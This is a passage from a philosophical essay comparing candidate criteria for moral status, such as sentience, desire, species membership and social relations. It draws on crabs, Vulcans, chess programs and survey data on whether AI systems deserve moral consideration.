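Pasandi and Pasandi turn these ideas into a scheme called RELATE, for assessing people's relationships with AI systems. They call the barrier to verifying consciousness in such systems "total" and ask what obligations arise from the relationships anyway. The scheme's four principles are that moral consideration arises from relational engagement, that it should be proportional to a system's capacity to respond and sustain a relationship, that it comes in degrees, and that nobody should extend it without taking into account the energy and minerals the system consumes. Assessors then place each interaction in one of four tiers.

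| Tier | Examples | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 0: tool use | Calculators, search engines | Designers' ordinary duties to users |
| 1: instrumental relation | Recommendation algorithms, code assistants | Tell users that the system adapts to them, and how |
| 2: affective relation | Chatbots that remember users and match their emotional tone | Designers answer for the emotional consequences |
| 3: deep relational bond | Companion apps such as Replika | Graduated moral consideration |

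Most of these obligations are owed to the user. A study that Pasandi and Pasandi cite found that users' mental health measurably deteriorated when the company behind Replika changed its chatbots' personalities. This is a good reason to regulate companion apps for the users' sake, just as the neighbour's property rights are a reason to spare the crab for the neighbour's sake. Even at the highest tier, Pasandi and Pasandi appeal to the unequal power between a system built to produce attachment and the person who becomes attached, which doesn't imply that the chatbot matters for its own sake.

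The principle about a system's capacities also brings back the properties approach, because an assessor who asks whether a chatbot can remember, adapt and sustain engagement is checking its properties. These properties are easier to detect than consciousness, but that isn't a reason to think they confer moral status.

### The history of exclusion

Relational theories also face a historical objection. In a passage that Delon quotes, the philosopher Lori Gruen writes that relational properties such as popularity and usefulness to others "have a long history of being used to exclude members of “out” groups". Slavery, for example, was a relation of ownership that courts and markets supported. If moral status came entirely from social relations, enslaved people's lack of standing in their society would have been a reason to think they mattered less.

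Coeckelbergh can reply that relations are open to criticism, and that the owners should have reflected on theirs. The strength of this reply depends on the standard the critic uses. If ownership was wrong because of what slaves suffered and wanted, the standard refers to properties of the slaves. A relational theorist could appeal to a different relation. With the motto "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", British abolitionists presented the slave as a member of a family as well as of a species. But the theorist would still have to explain why brotherhood should override ownership, and a being with no such tie to anyone would be unprotected.

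Theories based on properties have a bad history too, since Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that slaves could not deliberate. But anyone could refute that claim by talking to slaves, whereas the claim that slaves were legally property was true, because the people who used it as an excuse had made it true.

### How relations might affect moral status

Delon agrees with Gruen that many relations are irrelevant to moral status, but denies that all of them are. He argues against a view he finds in McMahan, that moral status gives everyone reasons and only a being's intrinsic properties can give reasons to everyone. On this view, a relationship gives reasons only to the people in it. For example, the fact that a child is yours gives you a special reason to feed her that a stranger doesn't have.

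Delon's clearest counterexample is vulnerability. A being is vulnerable if it can be harmed in the situation it is in, so two animals with the same bodies and minds can differ in how vulnerable they are. He compares vulnerability to weight, which an object has only in relation to its surroundings. Breeders have made farm animals dependent on people, so an abandoned cow is in danger where a wild animal might not be. Delon thinks everyone has a reason to protect such animals, and that the protection is owed to the animals themselves. If so, their moral status depends partly on their circumstances.

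Delon makes a similar argument about partiality. A woman has stronger reasons to look after her own cat than other people's cats. Her partiality is reasonable because the relationship is good for both of them, which is also why other people shouldn't interfere with it. If she neglects the cat, she wrongs it, and strangers have reason to step in or at least to blame her. Disgust and convenience don't make partiality reasonable. Being a pest is a relation, but Delon says that anyone deciding what to do about the mouse must also consider its capacities.

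McMahan could accept nearly all of this and describe it differently. A drowning swimmer has a claim to help that the people on the beach don't have, but nobody would say that her moral status rose when she got into trouble. She has had the same status as they have all along, and that status requires different things in different circumstances. Delon resists this description because he takes moral status to consist of the obligations we owe a being, so when the obligations change, the status does too. The dispute is therefore partly about what "moral status" means.

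On either description, relations don't determine which beings have moral status. Delon holds that only beings with needs, interests or well-being can have it. A painting may be valuable because of its history, but we owe it nothing. His account therefore supports Coeckelbergh and Gunkel much less than its title might suggest. It keeps a criterion such as sentience and adds that we may owe more to a sentient animal that depends on us.

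### Practice as a limit on what a criterion can achieve

Even if social practice is poor evidence of moral status and doesn't confer it, we may still have to take practice into account, because a criterion achieves nothing if people refuse to use it. The UK's sentience law covers crabs, yet cooks can still boil them much as before. In *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) draw on the history of attitudes to animals and expect psychological, social and economic factors to influence whether people regard AI systems as conscious. Even if philosophers agreed on a criterion, these factors would still influence the people who apply it.

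This is a reason to choose rules that people will follow, but it doesn't bear on what grounds moral status. Somebody who believes that all livestock farming wrongs animals can still support the RSPCA's scheme, which by RSPCA Assured's estimate grew by more than five million animals, or 8%, between 2024 and the end of 2025. She doesn't have to think that the scheme gives those animals everything they are owed.

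The limit of what is practicable also changes over time. Abolishing slavery, for example, once looked impracticable to many people. If unwillingness to change were a reason to weaken a criterion, the people who profit most from a practice could protect it by refusing to change.

### What the public says about animals and machines

Surveys record what people say, which is closer to judgment than to practice. But they help show whether the public supports current arrangements and whether it would support a proposed criterion.

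People in very different societies seem to connect moral standing with the capacity to feel. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026) reports on 1,255 participants in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how capable they thought it was of feeling pleasure and pain.

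People's attributions of moral status are strongly but not strictly related to consciousness. *Minds Matter* (Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik, 2026), an online guide to their data, describes a main survey of 1,143 people and a follow-up with 350 more that replicated its key findings. The researchers used direct questions, moral dilemmas and questions about a range of entities. Their preprint, *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*, reports that participants attributed moral status to some things without consciousness and denied it to some things with consciousness. Answers also depended on respondents' backgrounds.

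A survey of Americans and AI researchers found a similar pattern. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked respondents whether the welfare of various groups should be protected "for their own sake" (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They explained that welfare meant a group's rights, interests or well-being. By "subjective experience" they meant consciousness in the broad sense, which covers perceiving as well as feeling. The table gives the percentage who agreed somewhat or strongly.

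| Group | US public (765 answers) | AI researchers (520 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96 | 98 |
| Animals | 91 | 91 |
| The environment | 91 | 90 |
| Businesses and organisations | 49 | 47 |
| AI with subjective experience | 43 | 46 |
| AI without subjective experience | 22 | 12 |

Subjective experience roughly doubles the public's support for protecting an AI system, but sentientism would lead one to expect a much larger effect. Respondents gave an AI system that has experiences less support than a business, and far less than the environment, which presumably has no experiences. The figure for businesses also suggests that many respondents didn't understand "for their own sake" as philosophers do. They may have meant only that businesses deserve protection.

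Support also depends on the kind of protection. When Dreksler and colleagues asked people to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, 48% of the public agreed that the law should protect it from harm and mistreatment, 36% that it should have some civil and political rights, and 77% that it should be held accountable for its actions. The median member of the public would need to be 67% confident before giving such a system at least some moral consideration, which is far more confidence than a precautionary rule like Birch's would require.

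Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,526 people in France. They found strong support for directly valuing animal welfare in public decisions, and significant support for giving it at least as much consideration as human welfare, though French farms do not operate on that principle.

The wording of a question can make such results nearly useless. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,000 US adults agreed at least somewhat that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". Someone who thinks that dogs have feelings but robots don't could have agreed, so we can't tell from this figure how many people think robots feel anything. The way respondents are recruited can also affect results. The Sentience Institute, which studies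 attitudes to AI and animals, found in 2024 that people recruited through the online platform Prolific expressed less moral concern for AI than a nationally representative sample did, even after it controlled for demographic differences. Hirschhorn and her colleagues also recruited their paid respondents through Prolific.

### Inconsistent and changing practice

No criterion can match a practice that treats similar mice differently for no good reason. Anyone who asks for a match has to decide which part of the practice to keep, and why. The reason might be that pet owners know their mice better than pest controllers do. That is an argument about mice and the people who deal with them, and the mere fact that people keep mice as pets or kill them as pests adds little to it.

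Practice also changes. In 1981 Singer described a circle of concern that had expanded from the family to the nation and then to humanity, and he thought it should go on to include every being whose welfare our actions affect. But the circle has also shrunk in some respects. Some societies protected sacred animals that later generations killed, and gods and ancestors have lost much of the consideration they once received.

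Attitudes may barely change over short periods. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) presented results from a US survey of 3,500 people about AI and morality, conducted in 2021 and 2023. The Sentience Institute compared the two years and found statistically significant changes in only nine of 93 measures, although people attributed more of a mind to AI systems in 2023. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports from the same project's data that one in five US adults believed some AI systems were already sentient, and that 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The public has little settled opinion about machines for a criterion to match.

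If social practice partly determines moral status, a change in practice can change who matters. The first people to say that slaves mattered as much as their owners would then have been wrong, and would have become right only once practice changed. That is hard to believe, and they themselves said that slaves had mattered all along and that their society had failed to see it.

If social practice is only evidence about moral status, how much weight a change in practice deserves depends on what caused it. Doctors started giving newborns anaesthetics for surgery because they had learned more about infant pain, so the new practice was better evidence about newborns' moral status than the old one. But if people eat more meat because it has become cheaper, that change is not evidence that pigs matter less than before.

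## Comparing the candidate criteria when the demands conflict

No proposed criterion does best on all three demands. It is easy to tell that a crab isn't human, but hard to say why that should settle how a cook ought to treat it. If the crab feels pain, that is a much better reason to treat it carefully, but it is much harder to establish. Choosing a criterion therefore means deciding whether strength on one demand can make up for weakness on another.

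### Eight candidates

The table rates eight properties as criteria for having any moral status. The ratings are rough, and defenders of every candidate would dispute some of them.

| Candidate | Applicability | Justification | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species membership | High: a glance or a genetic test settles it | Low: it picks out one biological kind without saying why | Medium: it includes every human being but leaves out dogs |
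| Rationality | Medium: tests work for adults who speak, less well for anyone else | Low: a being that can't reason can still suffer | Low: it leaves out newborn babies |
| Sentience | Medium: there is graded evidence about crabs but little about machines | High: feelings give a being a stake in what happens to it | High: it includes babies and cats and leaves out cars |
| Consciousness | Medium: evidence of sentience counts, but theories disagree about machines | Medium: some experiences seem to give a being no stake in anything | Medium: it includes Vulcans, but also a creature that only ever sees blue |
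| Desire or agency | High or medium, depending on the definition | Medium: people can thwart a desire, but an unfelt one may not matter | Medium: it includes most animals, but perhaps also chess programs |
| Life | High: biologists agree about almost every case | Low: a tree has needs but apparently no point of view | Low: it includes yeast |
| Information | High: everything qualifies | Low: it is hard to see what a rock could lose | Low: it includes rocks |
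| Social relations | Medium: people can observe relations but disagree about which ones count | Low: a stray dog matters before anyone feeds it | Medium: it explains the care people give to pets, but leaves out strays |

Species membership and rationality would work better as criteria for full moral status. Most people give all human beings the same high status, and the capacity to govern one's own life is at least the kind of thing that might justify such a status.

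Information is the least familiar candidate. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds that everything that exists carries information and that the decay of information is bad for whatever carries it, so everything has some moral standing. He regards this as the most impartial view possible. It would include a sentient machine, which a strictly biological criterion of life would leave out. But a cook couldn't use it to decide whether to boil a crab, because the crab, the pot and the water would all have some moral standing. That decision would depend entirely on a further account of how much each of them counts.

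Donald Scherer's defence of life as a criterion also gives a reason to doubt information as one. He imagines two planets that nobody on Earth will ever know anything about. One, called Lifeless, has only rocks and weather, while the other, Flora, has plants that depend on one another. Scherer thinks some of what happens on Flora matters morally, but nothing that happens on Lifeless does. If he is right about Lifeless, carrying information isn't enough for moral status, because a planet of rocks carries plenty of it. His judgment about Flora is less secure, because a reader who would rather see Lifeless destroyed than Flora may be thinking of Flora's beauty, or of the animals that might evolve there.

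### Whether desire is easier to detect than sentience

Desire is probably the closest rival to sentience. Its main advantage is that biologists can observe what an animal works to get without first determining what it feels. The size of this advantage depends on what "desire" means.

DeGrazia and Millum define desire partly in terms of feeling, and Chalmers notes that Galen Strawson and Declan Smithies hold similar theories. On this definition, showing that a crab has desires requires showing that it is sentient. Replacing sentience with desire as the criterion would therefore not help when the evidence about sentience is weak.

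On a functional definition, a being desires something if it has an internal state that uses information about its surroundings to steer it towards that thing. A crab that keeps returning to the same shelter probably qualifies. So does a chess program, which ranks some positions above others and has the goal of winning, yet few people think switching it off in a winning position would wrong it. One could exclude the program by requiring long-term plans, or preferences that the being can revise, but each added requirement makes the criterion harder for biologists to apply. Kagan thinks even minimal agency is enough for moral standing. That makes the criterion easy to apply, but he then has to explain what the chess program lacks.

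When Chalmers says that Vulcans have desires, he means a more demanding kind of desire. He draws on Melinda Vadas's distinction between desires that rest on feeling, such as wanting good food because one will enjoy it, and desires that don't. His own desire to advance science, for example, could rest only on his judgment that science is important. He thinks such desires matter morally about as much as those that rest on feeling. This is plausible for a being that can judge a goal to be important, but it would be harder to show that a crab makes such judgments than to show that it feels pain.

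Neuroscience gives some support to separating desire from feeling. Chalmers cites Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, which researchers assign to different brain systems that can each operate without the other. If this is right, an animal's hard work for a reward shows that it wants the reward, but not necessarily that it enjoys it. Wanting would then be easier to establish than liking, and such tests would be weaker evidence of sentience than they appear. But the finding concerns brains that have both systems, so it doesn't establish what value wanting would have for a being that had never been able to like anything.

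In *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, Wilcox (2017) argues that desire and sentience are more closely connected than this. He understands pleasant sensations in terms of the satisfaction of desires. He thinks a being with desires can also have beliefs, and that a being with both can act for reasons, which is what he means by agency. On his view, every sentient being is therefore an agent, but there could also be rational agents without feelings, like the angels Kant imagined.

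If Wilcox is right, a crab is at least as likely to be an agent as to be sentient, because any evidence that it feels pain is also evidence that it is an agent. But agency in his sense also requires phenomenal consciousness, so watching a crab choose between shelters isn't enough to show that it is an agent. A crab is more likely to be an agent than to be sentient only to the extent that it might be a conscious agent without feelings, and that seems unlikely. For animals, then, the choice between the two criteria makes little practical difference, though it could make a large difference for machines.

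People find it easier to believe that machines could think than that they could feel. In a 2022 study, Pauketat and Anthis asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, whether future AI systems could have various capacities. The average answer was 70.9 for cognitive capacities and 38.6 for emotions. Campaigners might therefore persuade more people by basing the case for machines' moral status on cognition. But that would not show that cognition is what matters, even if people are right that machines will think.

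### Sentience and consciousness

Kagan imagines a creature that only sees blue, and thinks people would be much more willing to grant it moral status if it also wanted to see blue. Basl likewise thinks that experiencing colours is not enough for moral status, but that a conscious being with desires or preferences would qualify. Both seem to be looking for something more than consciousness alone.

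Luke Roelofs proposes that a being has moral status if it has "motivational sentience", meaning any form of consciousness whose felt character can give it reasons to act. Pleasure and pain qualify, as does a Vulcan's conscious sense that a project is worth pursuing, but merely seeing blue does not. This criterion fits intuitions about Vulcans and the creature that only sees blue better than either sentience or consciousness does. It would make no difference to the cook, since a crab with any conscious motives almost certainly has pleasant or unpleasant ones. It could matter a good deal for machines, because the neuroscientist Michael Graziano expects the first conscious machines to have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

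The strength of the case for Roelofs's criterion depends on whether readers imagine Vulcans correctly. Vulcans lack emotional pleasures and pains as well as bodily ones, which readers may overlook. A man whose whole body is numb from an anaesthetic can still be pleased that he survived a car crash, but a Vulcan couldn't be. A Vulcan scientist would feel no satisfaction if her life's work succeeded and wouldn't mind if it burned. Some readers who first thought it monstrous to kill a Vulcan may become less sure once they imagine this, although Chalmers takes this into account and doesn't change his mind.

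Kagan offers a principle that might settle such cases. He says that the interests relevant to moral status are those that matter to the being itself, or that it cares about. This seems to require both a subject to whom things can matter and something at stake for that subject. The blue creature may be such a subject, but it has nothing at stake. A tree has needs, but apparently there is no subject to whom meeting them matters. A Vulcan has experiences and goals, so it seems to meet both requirements.

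Each side can read its own theory into "matters to". Singer says that kicking a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because a stone can't suffer, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being tormented. Kagan replies that a stone has no preferences or goals either, so the comparison can't show whether these or the capacity to suffer are what's important. He thinks his alien robots care about their plans even though they experience nothing. A sentientist will say that the robots only behave as if they cared.

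### Species and other classes

Species membership, by contrast, is easy to apply but hard to justify. Appealing to what is normal for a being's kind, as Scanlon does, improves the justification. But this reason doesn't depend on biology, so it should apply to other classes too. If later language models became rational, an early one that can do very little would gain the status of a rational being without having changed.

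A defender could reply that the early model and its successors don't belong to the same class in the relevant sense. Someone would then have to choose how to classify machines, such as by manufacturer, design or use, and each scheme would give the early model a different status. Species membership was attractive because nobody had to make such a choice.

Criteria based on potential face a similar difficulty. Engineers might be able to give the early model the abilities of its successors, in which case it arguably already has the potential for them. DeGrazia and Millum suggest a more defensible version that depends on whether a being will in fact develop the capacity, because what people do to it now will then affect it later. This version explains why it is wrong to harm a fetus that will become a child, but it is harder to apply because it requires predicting what will happen to the being.

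### Adding up the scores

When one candidate is better justified and another is easier to use, we might score them and add up the results. Suppose someone gives sentience, desire and species membership the following illustrative scores between 0 and 1.

| | Applicability | Justification | Fit | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
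| Desire | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Species membership | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

With equal weights, each total is the average of the three scores, and sentience ranks first. If applicability gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two demands get 0.2 each, the total for sentience is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62. The order then reverses, with species membership first and sentience last, even though the scores are unchanged.

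If justification and fit split the remaining weight equally, the leading criterion depends on how much weight applicability gets. Sentience leads below about 45 per cent, desire leads between about 45 and 50 per cent, and species membership leads above 50 per cent.

A minister who needs a law that inspectors can enforce might give applicability most of the weight, while a philosopher might give it none. They can't determine from the scores which weights are right, and anyone who cares mainly about the result could choose weights that produce it.

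One could also require a minimum score. If a criterion must score at least 0.4 for justification, species membership is ruled out under either weighting, leaving sentience and desire. But a minimum of 0.6 for applicability would rule out sentience instead. So a minimum for justification needs a defence that doesn't apply equally to a minimum for applicability.

### Whether ease of use can make up for a missing justification

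Suppose neuroscientists invent a better brain scanner and the applicability score for sentience rises from 0.5 to 0.7. With the weights that favour applicability, its overall score rises from 0.62 to 0.74, overtaking desire and drawing level with species membership. But the scanner would only tell people about pain that already mattered. It wouldn't make a crab's pain a better reason to spare the crab, so the scores can't be measuring which property is the ground of moral status.

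Ease of use therefore can't make up for a missing justification when the question is what grounds moral status, because it isn't the right kind of reason. This also explains why a criterion must meet a minimum standard of justification. A property might ground moral status even if nobody could detect it, but not if it gave nobody a moral reason.

Ease of use matters a great deal when choosing a test to use in practice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an elaborate test would identify 95 of every 100 sentient animals, but only one kitchen in five would use it. A simple rule would identify 80 of every 100, and nine kitchens in ten would follow it. If every kitchen handles the same mix of animals, the elaborate test would protect 19 of every 100 sentient animals and the simple rule would protect 72, which makes the simple rule a much better choice even though it is less accurate.

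But the simple rule is useful only because it covers many of the animals that matter. A rule to protect every animal whose English name begins with C would be even easier to follow, and it would protect crabs, cats and cows. Nobody would defend that rule, because it protects them by accident and leaves out lobsters and dogs. Species membership scored 0.1 for justification as a ground for moral status, but it might score much higher as a test for full moral status if treating all humans alike prevents terrible mistakes about people whose abilities others underestimate.

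Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, uses Amartya Sen's distinction between basic and derived moral principles. A principle is basic for someone if no change in their factual beliefs would make them revise it, and derived otherwise. "Stun crabs before boiling them" is a derived principle for most people who accept it, since they would drop it if they became certain that crabs feel nothing. "Don't cause pointless suffering" is a better candidate for a basic one. Lovering points out that because basic principles don't depend on the facts, they should hold for any conceivable being, including beings that don't exist. It would be strange to require that people be able to apply such a principle with present instruments, but it is reasonable to require this of a derived principle, whose purpose is to guide people in their actual circumstances.

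### Whether the demands are independent

Adding up scores also assumes that the three demands measure different things. If they overlap, the total counts the same consideration more than once.

The overlap between justification and fit is clearest if people justify criteria by reflective equilibrium. Agreement with intuitions then counts twice, once as part of a principle's justification and once as fit. If the three demands have equal weight and half of every justification score comes from agreement with intuitions, that agreement determines half of the total score, a third through fit and a sixth through justification. Justifying reasons that don't depend on intuitions determine only a sixth.

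This favours candidate criteria that fit what people already believe about moral status. Some of those beliefs are unreliable because they depend on whether an animal has fur, and counting them twice gives fur even more influence on the comparison.

Someone who agrees with Singer that intuitions about cases have no presumptive authority can treat justification and fit as separate demands, but then has little reason to give fit any weight. Anyone who does trust intuitions has already counted them under justification. Giving fit a full third of the weight would require holding that intuitions are good evidence but play no part in justification, which is an odd combination.

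A more modest solution is to set some judgments aside for testing the argument, as a statistician tests a formula on data she didn't use to find it. One could build the argument for sentience from cases about human patients and anaesthetics, and only then ask what it implies about someone who beats a wild bird to death. If the verdict is plausible, it adds support that the argument didn't already have. The separation is never complete, because anyone who thinks about anaesthetics already has opinions about birds, but it is better than using every case both to build the argument and to test it.

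Applicability and fit overlap too, for a different reason. People form habits around differences they can see. A society could easily learn to treat humans and pigs differently, but no society could have based its customs on which animals have nociceptors before nociceptors were discovered. Species membership therefore does well on both demands partly because it is visible. Its agreement with long-standing practice would be stronger evidence for it if people could have sorted beings by sentience just as easily and had chosen not to.

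### Wilcox's demands on an ideal account

Other authors have drawn up different lists. Wilcox says an ideal account of moral status would use the property that grounds this status to explain the main ways it is wrong to treat beings that have it. If possible, the account should name a single property that is necessary and sufficient for moral status. It should also explain why the property is valuable and why a being without it can't have moral status. It should either include every sentient being or plausibly explain why the interests of merely sentient beings don't matter.

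Most of these requirements concern justification, although the one about sentient beings is partly about fit. The list doesn't include detectability. Wilcox leaves open exactly which animals are sentient, and assumes that vertebrates, some cephalopods and at least some crabs and lobsters are. That is sensible for someone trying to find what grounds moral status. Köhler's two requirements for a minimalist condition are nearly the opposite, because he was asking what people could use, so he didn't need to explain what makes the property valuable.

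Wilcox's requirement about treatment is stricter than the demand for a good reason why a property confers moral status, because a property might explain why a being matters without making clear what people owe it. Sentience explains very well why the cook shouldn't hurt the crab, but it less obviously explains what is wrong with killing the crab painlessly or keeping it in a comfortable tank. Wilcox argues that agency explains all three, because pain frustrates a being's desires, death deprives it of future satisfactions, and confinement takes away its choices about how to live.

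The agency account implies that painless killing and comfortable confinement wrong a crab, but this is an advantage only for someone who already believes it. Someone who doubts it could count the implication against the account. Wilcox's explanation of why pain is bad is also doubtful. Most people would say that they want a toothache to stop because it hurts, whereas Wilcox holds that the pain is bad because of the frustrated desire.

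The preference for a single property is a preference for simplicity, which is not part of any of the other demands. Wilcox supports it by pointing out that humans and other animals share an evolutionary history and much of their psychology, so it would be surprising if they mattered for unrelated reasons. He also thinks an account with several sufficient conditions may be redundant if the same beings satisfy all of them. These are fair reasons to look for one property first, but they are weaker for machines, whose history and psychology may be nothing like ours.

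In *Agential value*, Delon also challenges sentientism but assumes that only individuals, not ecosystems, have welfare and moral status. Critics who stress agency can therefore agree with sentientists about much of what moral status requires.

### Warren's seven principles

Warren (1997) denies that any single property will do. She proposes seven principles, which say roughly the following.

1. Respect for life: nobody should kill or harm a living organism without a good reason.
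2. Anti-cruelty: nobody should kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless there is no other feasible way to achieve something important to human beings or to others with a stronger moral status.
3. Agent's rights: moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including rights to life and liberty.
4. Human rights: human beings who are capable of sentience but not of moral agency have the same rights, within the limits of their capacities.
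5. Ecology: living things that are important to their ecosystems, as well as species and habitats, can have a stronger status than their own properties would give them.
6. Mixed communities: animals that live in a community with human beings also have a stronger status than their own properties would give them.
7. Respect for others' attributions: as far as is feasible and morally permissible, moral agents should respect one another's views about what has moral status.

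Some principles rest on properties of the being itself, namely life, sentience and moral agency, while the rest depend on its relations to others. The principles also limit one another. For instance, a farmer may kill a weed to feed people, and nobody has to respect a neighbour's belief that only men have rights.

A crab is alive and probably sentient. Boiling it alive breaks the anti-cruelty principle because the cook could feasibly make dinner by stunning it first. If the crab were a child's pet, or kept a reef healthy, the cook would have further reasons to leave it alone. If biologists showed that crabs feel nothing, he would still need a good reason to kill it because it is alive, though dinner would presumably be good enough. The yeast in his dough has the same weak claim.

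Warren's principles match ordinary attitudes more closely than any single property does, and they give the cook some guidance even while the evidence about crabs is incomplete. But they are harder to justify, since each of the seven needs its own reason and the order of priority among them needs further reasons.

### Lovering's criticism

Lovering objects to Warren's view that moral status increases with a being's morally relevant properties only up to a threshold, above which everyone has full and equal moral status. He doesn't object to her use of several properties. He considers two of her arguments for the threshold.

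Warren gives a pragmatic argument for equal basic rights, saying that without them few of us could hope to live well. Lovering replies that this argument conflicts with her own definition, on which a being has moral status only if its needs matter in their own right and not merely because protecting it benefits others. He adds that if people may assign moral status according to what helps their group flourish, racists and sexists could do the same.

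Warren could answer that benefits to society count only when an individual's own properties don't settle their moral status. Normal adults are all moral agents, so no argument about benefits could take away their rights because of race. Lovering points out that this leaves infants unprotected, because Warren concedes that their own properties don't give them full moral status. A racist could therefore grant full moral status only to white infants without overriding anyone's rights as an agent.

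A better answer is that if all adult agents count equally, any calculation of benefits has to include the parents of every infant. Excluding some infants would harm their parents terribly, so the racist's policy would fail the pragmatic test. But this answer protects infants for their parents' sake, which brings back the more serious of Lovering's objections, the conflict with Warren's definition.

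Warren also argues that the threshold accounts for many people's belief that humans count for more than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees for more than mice, but that all humans count equally. Lovering replies with a being he calls "quasigod", which has the morally relevant properties to a degree millions of times greater than a human-like extraterrestrial. If you had to let one die, the threshold implies that tossing a coin would be the only fair way to choose. Lovering finds this strongly counterintuitive. He says the same about two ordinary adults who differ only in how well they can reason, and thinks it would be worse if the better reasoner died.

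Many readers will find that last verdict repellent, which is a reason to distrust the intuition about quasigod too. As in the trolley cases with zombies, the choice between quasigod and the extraterrestrial also doesn't isolate moral status, because quasigod presumably has far more to lose by dying.

Lovering's worry about the threshold doesn't depend on these cases. If more reasoning ability or self-awareness raises a being's status up to a certain point, something has to explain why it stops doing so beyond that point. He cites McMahan for the suspicion that people adopt the threshold only to rescue their belief in equality, although McMahan doesn't necessarily endorse it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* similarly concludes that no principled view can combine the equality of persons with their superiority over other animals. If that is correct, the problem affects most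 people's beliefs and not just Warren's theory, and nobody could justify a criterion that fitted those beliefs perfectly.

### Sentience as the only basis

*Why Sentience Should be the Only Basis of Moral Status* (2024) argues, against pluralism, that an account based on sentience alone avoids redundancy and explains more than accounts that add agency, empathy or sociality. For example, if a dog's capacity to suffer already settles whether the dog matters, its capacity for friendship seems to add nothing to that question.

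Simplicity is also a reason to discount some of Warren's advantage in fit. Someone who can use seven principles, and add another whenever a case goes wrong, can match almost any set of convictions, so a single principle that gets most of the same cases right has passed a harder test. The pluralist can reply that simplicity doesn't make a theory better if it leaves something out, and that morality may just be complicated.

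The objection that agency and sociality are redundant criteria is strongest for animals, in which they occur alongside sentience. It doesn't apply to a machine that has plans but no feelings, because any moral status it had would have to rest on something other than sentience. The two sides disagree about whether such a machine matters morally, so a preference for fewer criteria can't settle the question.

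The article also accepts consequences that most people would resist. It argues that if sentience is the only basis for moral status, the distinction between persons and nonpersons can't hold, and we ought to favour the interests of other animals far more often than we tend to suppose. A sentientist who thinks that persons have additional rights, as DeGrazia and Millum do, would have to reject at least the first consequence. Accepting these consequences, rather than counting them as objections, gives a simple justification priority over fit with intuitions and practice.

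### Acting without choosing one criterion

People may have to act before they have settled which of these views is right. Suppose an engineer is 70 per cent confident that only sentient beings have moral status, and 30 per cent confident that beings with complex goals have it too. She is deciding whether to dismantle a machine that has complex goals but, she is certain, no feelings.

Gustafsson and Torpman defend a rule called My Favourite Theory, under which she should follow the view she finds most probable, and turn to the next most probable only where the first permits either choice. She should therefore leave the machine alone if she would gain nothing by dismantling it, but dismantle it if its parts would save her a minute's work. A calculation of expected value could give a different answer. If dismantling the machine would bring a benefit of 1, but do harm of 10 should the machine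 matter, the expected harm of 3 outweighs the benefit, so she should leave it alone. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord criticise My Favourite Theory for ignoring how much is at stake on the less probable view. Gustafsson and Torpman reply that the stakes under different moral theories often cannot be compared.

Unlike the weighted totals, probabilities also give justification and applicability separate roles. Suppose the cook thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that sentience is the ground of moral status and a 30 per cent chance that functional desire is. He puts the chance that crabs are sentient at 20 per cent and the chance that they have functional desires at 90 per cent. The chance that the crab matters is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 41 per cent. Most of that comes from desire, although he considers it the less likely ground, because he is much surer that crabs have it.

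A chess program certainly has functional desires, so by the same reasoning there is at least a 30 per cent chance that it matters morally. If the cook finds that absurd, he should lower his confidence that functional desire is the ground of moral status, which will also lower the figure for the crab. If he gives functional desire 5 per cent and sentience 95 per cent, the chance that the crab matters is 23.5 per cent, and most of that depends on whether crabs can feel.
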